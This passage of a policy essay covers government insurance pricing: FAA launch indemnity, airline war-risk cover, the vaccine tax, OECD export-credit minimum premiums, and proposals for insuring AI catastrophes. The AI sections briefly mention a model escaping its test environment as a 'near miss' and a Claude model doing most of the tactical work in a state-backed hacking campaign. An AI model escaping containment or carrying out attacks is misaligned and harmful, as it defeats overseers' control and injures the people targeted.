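All of this depends on accurate FAA estimates. In 2014 GAO warned that the estimates might be wrong because the agency had used the same method since 1988 without updating crucial figures such as the cost of a casualty. Suppose the FAA expects at most 20 casualties and values each at $3 million, so it requires $60 million of insurance. If an accident causes 20 casualties and courts award $9 million for each, claims total $180 million and the government owes $120 million that private insurance should have covered. An outdated figure can enlarge the subsidy without a vote, as inflation does in unemployment insurance.

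Supporters of the indemnity point to foreign competition. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* cites studies finding that China, France and Russia put no limit on what they would pay. Via Satellite's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004), reporting the fourth extension, quotes a description of the bill as risk-sharing that makes commercial launches possible against "very stiff competition". *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) still makes the argument and adds that private insurers have limited capacity for such large liabilities.

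No launch accident has ever produced claims above a company's insurance, so no country has had to honor its promise. The American promise is also weaker than an insurance contract. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"* (2018) explains that after a large accident the executive branch would have to send Congress a compensation plan, and Congress could refuse to pay, for example if the operator were foreign. That discretion suits a program meant to support a domestic industry, but it makes the cover less valuable to everyone.

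### Airlines after September 2001

Airlines generally can't fly without "war risk" insurance, which covers hijacking, sabotage and terrorism, because their loans and aircraft leases require it. After the September 11 attacks, insurers cancelled this cover for damage to people and property on the ground and sharply raised the price of the rest. The government first reimbursed airlines for premium increases over the level of September 4–10, 2001, as the U.S. Code's *Aviation Insurance* allowed. GAO found that 183 carriers received $68 million.

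The government then became the insurer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance*, the law required the FAA to base premiums on risk "to the extent practical". But in 2002 Congress extended the cover to aircraft and passengers and limited an airline's total premium to twice what it was paying the FAA for ground damage cover on June 19 of that year. The limit affected most premiums, so an airline's price depended more on its 2002 bill than on where it flew or how well it guarded its planes.

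The cover was also unusually broad, with no deductible. The FAA paid about $10 million in claims under the program, including $9.6 million after an airline employee took a parked SkyWest jet in 2012 and drove it into a terminal building. SkyWest was better placed than anyone to guard the plane, but it bore none of the insured loss.

The discount was large if industry estimates are right. AviationPros' *Airline Federal Insurance Discounts May End* reports that about 70 airlines paid roughly $150 million a year and would have paid at least $500 million for commercial coverage. The program collected $163 million in premiums in the 2013 fiscal year. At that rate, it would have needed 34 years to pay for losses like those of September 11, which cost aviation insurers about $5.6 billion.

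Presidential budgets proposed a $150 million deductible, and later a gradual return of the risk to private insurers. The airlines' trade association replied that ending the program would undermine the industry's "economic viability." But private insurers had been rebuilding capacity and cutting prices. Between April and August 2014, 17 of the 44 insured airlines switched to private cover, and those that stayed carried only about 4% of the traffic. The regular program ended on December 11, 2014, according to the FAA's *Aviation Insurance*. Its main beneficiaries had probably stopped defending it once it was no longer much cheaper than private cover.

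The FAA can still sell a policy for up to 90 days when an insurer cancels an airline's war cover. It charges the same rate as the cancelled policy, so its prices reflect private insurers' assessments of each airline's risk and it doesn't have to make its own. That rate is too low just after an attack because private insurers set it before they knew of the new danger.

### The vaccine tax

In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business, as ProPublica recounts. Congress responded with a program that compensates injured people without requiring proof of negligence and makes it harder to win large verdicts against manufacturers. A tax on each dose pays for the awards.

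The tax began with different rates for different vaccines. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation explains that the rates reflected the estimated probability and severity of bad reactions, which makes them a kind of risk-based premium. In August 1997 Congress replaced them with a rate of 75 cents per vaccine component.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose from 1988 | Tax per dose from August 1997 |
|---|---|---|
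| DPT (diphtheria, pertussis, tetanus) | $4.56 | $2.25 |
| MMR (measles, mumps, rubella) | $4.44 | $2.25 |
| Polio | $0.29 | $0.75 |
| DT (diphtheria, tetanus) | $0.06 | $1.50 |
| Hib, hepatitis B, chickenpox | Not taxed | $0.75 each |

The DPT rate used to be 76 times the DT rate, although the two vaccines differ only in the pertussis component. It is now one and a half times the DT rate.

The committee explains the change by saying that medical researchers thought the data could not support "fine gradations" of estimated harm and that a single rate was simpler. The lack of data is a weak reason for a single rate, because a 76-fold difference isn't a fine gradation. Congress could have kept two or three broad bands unless researchers also doubted the large differences, and the committee does not record any such doubt.

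Cost seems to have been a reason for the change too. While it was pending, Relias Media's *Vaccine Prices Should Drop* reported that the program had settled most claims for older injuries and could support itself on a lower tax. Manufacturers passed the tax on to buyers, and governments bought many of the doses. According to the Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments*, the health secretary proposed a flat 51-cent tax in 1995, which would have halved the industry's payments and saved $46.8 million on federal purchases in one year.

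The flat rate probably did little harm to safety. The old schedule charged $4.56 for any vaccine with a pertussis component, so a manufacturer that developed one with fewer side effects would have owed the same tax. Rates that vary by disease but not by manufacturer, as these did, raise the price of the riskier product without rewarding anyone for making it safer. A higher price can also do harm by discouraging vaccination, since vaccinated children protect others from infection.

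The tax was still 75 cents according to HRSA (2025), a briefing by the agency that runs the program. A House bill from July 2026 would raise it to $2.20 without restoring rates that differ by vaccine, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9672* (2026).

### Spillovers, and the case for an open grant

The economic argument for this kind of support is that some industries benefit people who never pay them. Launch companies, for example, train engineers who later work elsewhere and give the military more ways to reach orbit. If a company had to pay for all the harm it might do but could not charge for all the good it did, it might close even though the country would be better off if it stayed open.

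Suppose a launch company earns $5 million a year before accident losses, which are expected to average $12 million a year, and other people gain $20 million a year from its work. The country is $13 million a year better off with the company. But if the company has to pay a risk-based premium of $12 million, it loses $7 million a year and shuts down. Free cover keeps it open.

A fixed grant of $7 million would also keep it open, even if the company paid the full premium. The grant and cheap cover have different effects when the company can spend $3 million a year on a safety measure that cuts expected losses from $12 million to $4 million.

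| | Free cover | $7 million grant and risk-based premium |
|---|---|---|
| Company's profit without the measure | $5 million | $0 |
| Company's profit with the measure | $2 million | $5 million |
| What the company does | Skips it | Adopts it |
| Resulting expected losses | $12 million | $4 million |
| Expected cost to taxpayers | $12 million | $7 million |

The open subsidy costs less and leads to a safer company. Free cover is also poorly targeted. If two companies benefit the public equally but have expected losses of $12 million and $2 million, the riskier one gets six times as much help. Foreign competition doesn't change this, because it affects how much support a company needs, not what form the support should take.

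But the grant has to stay fixed. Companies facing high premiums would ask legislators to raise it whenever the premium rose, and doing so would cancel out the increase. A grant also can't buy insurance that nobody sells, which was the airlines' problem in September 2001. In that case the government may have to provide the cover itself, but it can still charge for it.

The practical obstacle is that open subsidies need votes, as Posner described for regulated fares. But the cost of a guarantee can be made public. In 2014 the transportation secretary told Congress that extending the airline program would cost the budget more than $1 billion over ten years.

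### The argument for AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization, now makes a similar case for artificial intelligence. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS argues that companies will use less AI if insurers withdraw, because for most American businesses "an activity that cannot be insured is an activity that is ...".

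CSIS also treats insurance as part of the competition over which country adopts AI faster. In March 2026 four Chinese agencies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialized insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves. CSIS doesn't recommend copying China's state-controlled insurers.

The evidence for the premise is mostly about insurers rather than adoption. Existing policies are generally understood to cover AI, and some insurers that have obtained permission to exclude it have not done so. AIG, for one, has said it has no current plans to. CSIS supports its forecast with analogies such as the 2012 sanctions that sharply cut Iranian oil exports by denying tankers insurance. But ports refused uninsured tankers, whereas a company can usually run a chatbot without cover if it accepts the risk. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS quotes,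 argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialized market will develop.

CSIS is on firmer ground about very large losses. Thousands of businesses use the same few models, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers can't spread that risk the way they spread house fires. The paper recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop in layers, modeled on the nuclear program:

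- Private cover would pay first. CSIS cites a figure of about $500 million from an industry report by insurers, brokers and AI researchers.
- A pool funded by the industry would pay next, up to the low tens of billions of dollars.
- The federal government would pay above that.

CSIS prefers this to the terrorism program, which the industry report criticized as a subsidy in practice. It also wants the backstop introduced last, after a database of AI incidents has provided evidence about the losses. The law should define in advance which failures qualify and who certifies them, in its view. Even the private layer would be hard to fill today, since OpenAI has reportedly obtained only up to $300 million of cover for AI risks.

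The proposal only partly fits its premise. Most of the exclusions concern ordinary claims, such as those over a chatbot's false statement or a biased hiring tool, which would never reach a federal layer that starts at tens of billions of dollars. A backstop might still bring insurers back by limiting their maximum losses, as the terrorism program did, but they would first have to be willing to bear the correlated losses below that layer.

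CSIS adds that if the optimists about insurability are right, the backstop would never trigger and so would cost nothing. That does not follow, because Abraham and Sharkey expect a market to develop, which does not rule out a catastrophe. A free backstop can also make a developer less careful long before anyone makes a claim.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also proposed following the nuclear example, but he wants governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance so that they pay for the danger they create. CSIS mainly wants insurance to be available so that adoption doesn't stall. The same layers of coverage could serve either aim, depending on who pays for them and how much.

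CSIS does not say whether the government should charge for its layer, how it should set the price, or whether members of the industry pool should owe equal shares, as reactor owners do, or shares based on risk. Its only comment on whether premiums would cover losses is that "premium adequacy follows arithmetically" once data on losses and independent checks on AI systems improve. That may hold for private insurers, who lose money if they charge too little, but governments have undercharged risky banks and flood-prone homes even when they had good estimates of the risk.

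The paper does include a possible basis for risk-based pricing. It recommends that licensed organizations verify AI systems, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the paper, and suggests that private insurers could charge less for verified systems. The government could also use the verification reports to set developers' shares of the pool, but CSIS doesn't propose this.

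## Export credits: an international floor under premiums

Export credit agencies insure loans to foreign buyers. If a Brazilian company borrows to buy German turbines and doesn't repay, Germany's agency pays the lender. Governments may underprice this cover to win orders for their own industries, as the United States does for rocket launches. But several governments can offer cover on the same purchase, so one government's discount gives the others a reason to offer a bigger one.

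Suppose exporters in two countries offer the same turbines at the same price, and the buyer needs a $100 million loan. The expected loss on insuring the loan is $9 million, and each government thinks the order is worth $5 million to its economy. If both charge $9 million, each wins half of such orders and gains an average of $2.5 million per order. A government that charges $8.9 million wins every order and gains $4.9 million on each, until the other cuts its premium to $8.8 million. Both have reason to keep cutting until the premium reaches about $4 million, where the subsidy equals the value of the order. Each country still wins half the orders, but the $5 million benefit from each order now goes to the foreign buyer.

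A government that refuses to cut its premiums too loses the orders, and its exporters can truthfully complain that their rivals get cheaper cover. If both governments agree to charge at least $9 million, each gains $2.5 million again.

### Closing one gap at a time

Rich countries made an agreement of this kind in 1978. The current version, the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), limits the terms that its eleven participants may offer on export loans repaid over two years or more. The participants include the United States, Japan and the European Union. The Arrangement exempts weapons and farm commodities. It is a "Gentlemen's Agreement" rather than a treaty, although a European Union regulation makes it law there.

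The early rules did not cover premiums. According to the OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), the participants raised minimum interest rates in 1983. Between 1985 and 1991 they restricted tied aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor's exports. *Long-Term Exposure Fee Advice*, from the US export credit agency Ex-Im Bank, describes premiums as one of the last major parts of export finance without common rules.

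In June 1997 the participants agreed that premiums should reflect risk and converge across agencies. They set minimum premiums for the risk of the buyer's country and for loans to its government. Agencies could still undercharge for the risk that a particular company would default, until a 2010 agreement set minimums for that too. In 2016 the participants agreed on firmer minimums for buyers in rich countries. The order of these rules suggests that governments kept competing on whatever terms remained unrestricted.

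### The formula

The participants sort countries into categories from 0 (safest) to 7 by how likely they are to service their foreign debts. The main dangers are war, expropriation, natural disaster and a government that stops money leaving the country. A statistical model scores each country on its payment record with the agencies and its financial and economic situation, and the participants then adjust the result for political risk. Unlike bank regulators, they publish their grades, but rating agencies already publish grades for most of the same governments.

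They also sort borrowers within each country. Governments and equally safe borrowers fall in category CC0, and companies range from CC1 to CC5 as their credit gets worse. In categories 1 to 7, the minimum premium rate (MPR), as a percentage of the loan, is

MPR = {[(*a* × HOR + *b*) × max(PCC, PCP) ÷ 0.95] × (1 − LCF) + *c* × PCC ÷ 0.95 × HOR × (1 − CEF)} × QPF × PCF × BTSF × (1 − min(TERM, 0.15))

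The first part of the sum covers country risk and the second covers buyer risk. The last column of the table applies the formula to a Brazilian company rated B+, well below investment grade. The company borrows $100 million, draws the money evenly over two years and repays it over the next nine.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | Coefficients for the country's category | 0.55, 0.35 |
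| *c* | Coefficient for the buyer's category within that country category | 0.35 |
| HOR | Horizon of risk: half the drawing period plus the whole repayment period, in years | 10 |
| PCC, PCP | Shares of the loan insured against the buyer's default and against country risks | 0.95 each |
| LCF | Discount for lending in the buyer's own currency, up to 0.2 | 0 |
| CEF | Discount for security that the buyer provides, up to 0.35 | 0 |
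| QPF | Adjustment for the quality of the cover, such as a small surcharge for a full guarantee | 1 |
| PCF | Surcharge for insuring more than 95% of the loan | 1 |
| BTSF | 0.9 if the borrower is safer than its own government, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| TERM | Discount on long loans to weak borrowers: 0.018 for each year of HOR above 10 | 0 |

HBOR's *Country Risk Classifications* (2026), the list that Croatia's export credit agency uses, puts Brazil in category 4. In that category, a company rated B+ belongs in buyer risk category CC3. The country part of the minimum premium is 0.55 × 10 + 0.35 = 5.85% of the loan, and the buyer part is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5%. The minimum premium is therefore 9.35%, or $9.35 million if the company pays it at the start. The money is outstanding for 5.75 years on average, so the premium costs about 1.6% a year.

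The next table gives the minimum on the same $100 million loan for other borrowers.

| Country | Category | Government borrower | Company rated B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 3 | $3.85 million | $8.80 million |
| Brazil | 4 | $5.85 million | $9.35 million |
| Nigeria | 6 | $10.20 million | $11.20 million |

These prices also move quickly when the risk changes. OeKB (2026), Austria's export credit agency, announced in February that Oman had improved from category 4 to 3, which cuts its government's minimum premium on this loan by $2 million. Cameroon was in category 6 in the OECD's *Country Risk Classifications of the Participants to the Arrangement* (2024) and is now in 7, which raises its government's minimum by a quarter, to $12.8 million. Agencies must apply a new category within five working days. Under the 18% cap on American flood premiums, Cameroon's increase would have taken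 two years. But the new price applies only to new loans, so nobody's existing bill rises, and foreign borrowers can't vote in the country that insures them.

### Discounts and market prices

A borrower that reduces the insurer's risk can get a lower price, within limits. Pledging equipment that a lender can easily repossess, such as locomotives, takes up to 25% off the buyer part. Assigning the income from a contract with a strong customer takes off up to 10%. With both discounts, the Brazilian company's minimum falls from $9.35 million to about $8.13 million. Depositing export earnings in a protected account abroad can instead move the loan one country category lower, and lending in local currency can take 20% off the country part. Without these limits, an agency could disguise any discount as a reward for good security.

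The formula doesn't apply to rich countries, where private lenders' prices can serve as the minimum. If banks provide at least a quarter of certain large shared loans on equal terms, an agency that joins them can't charge less than they do. For other loans, the agency chooses the closest market price, such as the yield on the borrower's bonds, but it generally can't charge less than a model's estimate of average market prices over the credit cycle.

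Because market prices include a return on capital, the floor in rich countries protects private lenders as well as taxpayers.

### Notice and the right to match

Agencies could still cheat by grading a weak company too generously. An agency must therefore give the other participants ten days' notice before committing more than 10 million SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $14 million, in two cases. The first is when it has rated a company better than the credit rating agencies do, and the second is when it has cut a company's premium in return for security. A participant that suspects an offer breaks the rules can ask for an explanation, which is due within two working days, and then for a meeting. The disputed terms can't take effect before that meeting.

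Participants may also match one another's terms, which removes most of the gain from undercutting. In the turbine example, the government that cuts its premium to $8.9 million no longer wins every order, because the other government matches the cut before the buyer decides. Each still wins half the orders but collects $100,000 less on each one.

### What world-trade rules add

The World Trade Organization's subsidies agreement prohibits export subsidies, including export credit insurance programs whose premiums are inadequate to cover their long-term operating costs and losses. The participants copied this test into the Arrangement in 1997, and according to the OECD they designed the 2010 rules partly to protect their agencies from WTO challenges to whole programs. National governments may impose the same duty. UKEF, the British agency, must aim for premiums that reflect its risks and leave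 no net cost to the taxpayer over time.

The WTO's test applies to a whole program, so an agency could pass it with a flat premium. Charging $8.03 million for each of the Brazilian and Nigerian government loans in the table would raise about as much as charging each its minimum. The Arrangement forbids this because Nigeria would pay less than its minimum. Competition would also make the flat price hard to sustain, because another agency could insure the Brazilian loan for $5.85 million and membership isn't compulsory.

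### The 2023 cut

In July 2023 the participants extended the standard maximum repayment period to 15 years, from 10 for most countries and 8.5 for rich ones, and introduced the TERM discount for weak borrowers. If the Brazilian company repaid over 14 years instead of nine, its horizon of risk would be 15 years, and its minimum premium would be $13.85 million without the discount and $12.6 million with it.

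Brazil's government would pay $8.6 million either way, because governments qualify only in categories 5 to 7. The company's premium therefore falls from 61% above its government's to 47% above. This change may have made the prices more accurate, even though it resembles the usual drift toward flatter prices. Weak borrowers that survive the first years of a loan tend to become less likely to default, so a formula that adds the same charge for every extra year would overcharge them on long loans.

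In 2021 the participants made another concession, letting agencies accept a 5% down payment, instead of the usual 15%, from governments in categories 5 to 7. TXF's *OECD ends Common Line on 95% cover* (2024) reports that they did not renew it in December 2024. Easier terms do not always become permanent, though larger loans to risky governments also exposed the agencies to larger losses.

### Where the floor leaks

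China and India are not participants, so their agencies can charge less than the minimum and need not notify anyone. A participant may match their offers too, after making every reasonable effort to verify them. Matching makes undercutting pointless among participants, but when the competing lender has not committed to a floor, it permits the competitive premium cuts that the Arrangement was meant to stop.

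The rules also let the most optimistic agency set the price. If two agencies put an unrated company in different buyer categories and can't agree, the stricter one may use the more generous category. Moving the Brazilian company from CC3 to CC2 would save it $1.16 million.

Borrowers with different risks can also face the same minimum premium. Nigeria, Egypt and Ecuador are all in category 6, so their governments would each pay a premium of at least $10.2 million on the loan in the table. An agency may charge the weakest of them more, but a rival agency can offer the minimum. The strongest may borrow without insurance, which leaves the agencies with the weaker ones. Category 7 is broader still. Its riskiest countries should "in principle" pay extra, but each agency decides how much.

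Companies with the same rating can also pay different premiums. A B+ company pays 27% more in Nigeria than in Indonesia. Lenders may recover less after a default in Nigeria, which would justify some of the difference, but the categories are only a rough measure of risk.

### Have agencies covered their costs?

The participants compare the minimum premiums with agencies' actual losses and private prices, and adjust the minimums if necessary. The OECD's *Export credits* explains that agencies also report their cash flow every year, partly to check whether they are meeting their duty to cover long-term costs.

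Figures from the OECD (2024) show how long such a check takes. Austria's agency took in about 100 million SDR more than it paid out from 1999 to 2005, then lost 270 million in 2006. By the end of 2010 it had a surplus of about 130 million over the twelve years. Its prices would have looked more than high enough in 2005 and far too low a year later.

Austria's surplus is encouraging but weak evidence that the floor works. It comes from one agency, and the figures include short-term insurance, which the Arrangement doesn't cover. Agencies collect most premiums at the start of a loan and pay claims years later, so a growing agency looks healthier than it is. Income also includes money recovered on defaults from before 1999, although the minimums did not apply to those loans.

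### Why exporters accept a minimum

A government acting alone finds it hard to refuse its exporters a discount that their rivals already have. Once the rivals' governments accept the same minimum premium, exporters lose their best argument for a discount, and they lose few orders when refused one. Exporters have reasons to support such a deal, because the subsidy would mostly go to foreign buyers and any company could be undercut next. The *Statement on the Future of the OECD Arrangement*, issued by Business at OECD and the European Banking Federation in June 2026, called the Arrangement a "cornerstone of the global trading system".

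But exporters can still lobby together for a lower common minimum. According to TXF's *OECD reform too much talk too little action*, cheaper minimum premiums for environmental and social projects were among the most popular changes in an industry survey. The pressure to lower the minimum grows with the share of rivals outside the agreement. If a third government sold cover for $4 million in the turbine example, the two participants would lose every order at $9 million and gain nothing by matching the lower price.

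Global Trade Review's *Rearranging export finance* (2026) reports that a new round of talks began this year, three years after the last reform. In May the G7 finance ministers called for the talks to finish quickly, citing "mounting competitive pressure of non-OECD countries". Negotiators have not published their agenda, but the broadest support seems to be for easier terms on critical minerals, where participants want to reduce China's dominance of processing.

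## Not knowing the risk: the case for equal AI premiums

Export credit agencies can grade borrowers by risk because countries and companies have defaulted many times. But no AI developer has yet caused a loss large enough to reach a public backstop. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents and US lawsuits and found that the incidents mainly involve misinformation and the lawsuits mainly involve intellectual property. These cases are little help in estimating the chance of an attack on the power grid or an engineered pandemic.

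The missing record supports a simple argument for equal premiums:

1. Nobody can estimate the chance that a particular developer will cause a catastrophe.
2. So nobody can rank developers by how dangerous they are.
3. So every developer should pay the same premium.

The claim that nobody can estimate the chance is hard to dispute. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) proposed bonds whose buyers would lose money after an AI catastrophe. They assumed an expected loss of 2% of the invested money a year, a figure they presented as their own estimate. They expected investors to demand 10% to 14% a year for bearing that risk because the true probability is so uncertain. But the rest of the argument doesn't follow from this uncertainty.

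### Ranking without a number

People can often tell which of two risks is greater without knowing the size of either, and nuclear insurers have worked this way. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from the premiums on American reactors that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000 years of operation. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

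Yet the insurers still charge some sites more than others based on their engineers' reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the premium differences from such reports at up to about 40%. The engineers' ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with the industry's own confidential safety index. This agreement is weaker evidence than a long record of accidents would be, since all the inspectors could be missing the same problems.

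Cyber insurers seem to know their total risk better than each customer's risk. In 2017, a year with two major worldwide attacks, their claims came to only 32.4% of premiums, so they had charged enough overall. Trout adds that this is little evidence that they priced each customer accurately.

Flat and risk-based premiums both require an estimate of the total risk, so not knowing the total is no reason to prefer flat ones. Suppose a government thinks that four developers' risks are in the proportions 1, 1, 2 and 4, and wants to collect $400 million a year. It can charge each developer $100 million, or charge them $50 million, $50 million, $100 million and $200 million. If it later learns that each developer's risk is ten times what it thought, every bill rises tenfold under either method.

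A ranking shows which developers should pay more but not how much more, so a government with only a ranking could sort them into two or three groups and keep the price differences modest.

It would be wrong to charge all AI developers the same premium, even if nobody could tell the careful ones from the careless ones. If one company trains ten large models a year and another trains one, an insurer that knows nothing else about them should expect higher losses from the first. An insurer that can't judge care therefore has reason to charge every developer the same rate per model or per unit of computing power. That price is still flat, but it produces very different bills.

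### How much weight a company's own record deserves

An insurer that had no evidence to distinguish its customers would have to charge all of them the average. Actuaries use a formula that moves the price away from the average as evidence builds up:

premium = *Z* × own estimate + (1 − *Z*) × pool average, where *Z* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

The "own estimate" is the yearly loss estimated from the customer's own record, *Z*, the credibility, is the weight given to that record, and *n* is the number of observations, usually years. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* defines *k* as the variance in one customer's yearly losses due to luck, averaged over all customers, divided by the variance in true expected losses between customers. *k* is large when luck causes much more variation than the true differences between customers do. When *n* equals *k*, the customer's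 own record and the pool average get equal weight.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the public insurer $10 billion, and half the developers have a 0.55% chance of causing one each year while the other half have a 1.45% chance. The average expected loss is $100 million a year per developer. Catastrophes this rare make *k* about 490, but I use 495 to get round numbers. After five years, *Z* is 5 ÷ (5 + 495), or 1%.

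A developer with five clean years then pays 1% of zero plus 99% of $100 million, which is $99 million. A developer that caused a $10 billion catastrophe in those five years has an average loss of $2 billion a year, so it pays $20 million plus $99 million, or $119 million. The price is almost flat even though one of them caused a disaster. Larger differences in risk between the companies wouldn't change this much. If half had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe and half had a 1.9% chance, *k* would fall to about 121 and *Z* would rise to only 4%.

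So the formula supports nearly equal premiums if catastrophes are the only evidence. Actuaries rarely stop there when losses are rare.

### Near misses

Most drivers go years without a crash, so car insurers have a milder version of the problem. In *Near-miss telematics in motor insurance*, Guillen, Nielsen and Pérez-Marín (2021) combine a baseline premium with extra charges for near misses, such as braking suddenly to avoid a collision. The insurer can update these charges every week. Guillen notes in a presentation on the method that near misses correlate with claims.

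For an AI developer, a near miss might be a model escaping its test environment or a criminal almost completing an attack with a model's help. Suppose half the developers average two near misses a year and half average six. If near misses occur at random, *k* is only 1, and after five years *Z* is 83%.

If every near miss were equally likely to turn into a catastrophe, a developer with two a year would pay about $58 million and one with six would pay about $142 million. But nobody can check whether they are equally likely, because there are no AI catastrophes to compare with the near misses. An insurer that thought only half of the difference reflected real danger could set the prices half as far from the average, at $79 million and $121 million.

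Reporting is the harder problem. A sensor in a car records sudden braking automatically, but AI developers mostly discover their own near misses and choose what to publish. In November 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model against dozens of targets. The model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. An insurer could count this against Anthropic, because its model did the hacking, or in its favor, because the company noticed. A company that never looked would have had nothing to report, so charging for each reported event would reward developers for not looking. The government would need to require reports, punish concealment and charge less for near misses that developers caught themselves.

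### Test scores in place of loss tables

Trout and colleagues propose using tests as a substitute for loss records when pricing insurance for businesses that use AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, and testers can find its upper range by attacking the system. They estimate probability by running the system many times under ordinary conditions and counting failures. Exposure is how much the business uses the system. The next two terms adjust for safeguards and for the industry, and the accumulation term covers the chance that one fault hits many customers at once.

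For example, suppose a customer-service agent handles 2 million conversations a year, fails badly in one of every 100,000, and costs the business $50,000 each time. The expected loss is $1 million. With multipliers of 0.9 for good safeguards, 1.2 for a risky industry and 1.3 for accumulation, and a 10% profit margin, the premium is $1.56 million. Tests can support a price like this because failures this frequent show up in them.

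Directly testing for catastrophes can't show how likely they are. If testers ran a model a million times without one, they could say with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about three in a million per use. At that rate, a model used a billion times a day could still cause 3,000 catastrophes a day. Trout and colleagues don't claim that such testing can measure the risk. They expect catastrophe cover to need other arrangements, such as an insurer that developers own jointly, with the government as a backstop. Several of them work for insurers or AI companies, which have an interest in a working insurance market.

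Tests are better for comparing models. If one model completes a dangerous hacking task in 50 of 1,000 attempts and another in 10, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Other things being equal, the first model would be more useful to an attacker, but its developer may give it better safeguards or sell it to fewer people.

Governments may have the most relevant test results. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could share summary scores from classified tests of whether models help people build weapons or attack computer systems. A public insurer could use these scores directly, but a developer would struggle to contest a surcharge based on evidence it couldn't see, whereas a bank knows its own rating.

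### Paying experts to tell the truth

Another proposal relies on expert opinion about the catastrophe itself. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) would require developers of models above a certain size to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. Size is measured by computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

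The survey would reward honest answers through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than the respondents predicted earn a bonus.

Suppose 30% of the experts put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but the group had predicted that only 20% would. In Prelec's method, the bonus depends on the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the predicted share, so "above 1%" scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or 0.41, and "below 1%" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or −0.13. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so someone who sincerely holds a view expects the group to underestimate how common it is. They therefore expect an honest answer to earn the largest bonus, as long as most of the others are honest too.

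Developers have a reason to lie, because a low estimate could save them more in fees than they would earn from a bonus. Trout suggests making the bonuses much larger, or leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. Under the second option, a developer's answers would affect only its rivals' fees, which would make an agreement to understate the danger harder to keep. But it would also give each developer a reason to exaggerate the danger from the others.

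Trout would also fine collusion, pay whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent experts. He wants developers in the survey partly because the government would struggle to match what they know, but independent experts have the same disadvantage. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing, although the available studies fit the theory.

It is also unclear how much the fee would reflect differences between companies. Trout criticizes the old federal fee for reactors because it depended only on a plant's power output and so did not reward other kinds of care. His own fee would depend on computing power, and his sample survey question asks about a model of a given size, not a particular developer's model. Two companies that trained models of the same size would pay the same fee unless the survey also asked about each company, as his mention of individualized fees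 implies. If one of them found a way to make such models safer and the experts lowered their risk estimates for everyone, its competitors' fees would fall too.

### What current ratings of developers show

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a public ranking of developers. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

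The three leaders held the same places in the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025), but over the next seven months Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If the index is right, an annual premium based on the December order would have overcharged Meta and undercharged xAI by July.

The grades may also reflect companies' willingness to answer questions. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that four companies did not respond to the survey, including the three that failed. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download and modify. The ranking also depends on what the reviewers count, since Anthropic led overall but OpenAI led in risk assessment.

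A more serious limitation is that the index grades a company's practices, but expected loss also depends on what its models can do. Anthropic, which has the best grade, also built Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. The US government barred the company from releasing it to foreigners in June 2026 and lifted the ban about two weeks later. If a careful developer is half as likely as a careless one to have an accident, but its model could do three times the damage, its expected loss is 50% higher.

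Some changes affect every company at once. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. If all four became more dangerous together, their risk ranking would stay the same, but the total premium should rise.

As with examiners' ratings of banks, mistakes in the index justify a flat price only if its grades are no better than guesses, and nobody has shown that. But the index was not designed for pricing. Reti and Weil want a separate Catastrophic Risk Index that combines outside tests and audits, and would base part of each developer's payment on it. Reti runs a startup that quantifies AI risk, so he could gain from such a system.

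Their pricing is also a counterargument to the idea that uncertainty should make prices equal. They expect investors to charge the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If investors added five times the expected loss, $100 million of cover would cost $6 million a year for a developer with an expected loss of 1% a year and $18 million for one with 3%. The prices would differ by $12 million, although the expected losses differ by only $2 million. Investors who charge more for uncertainty would therefore widen the gap between the two prices, if they trusted the index.

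### Models that change and models that notice

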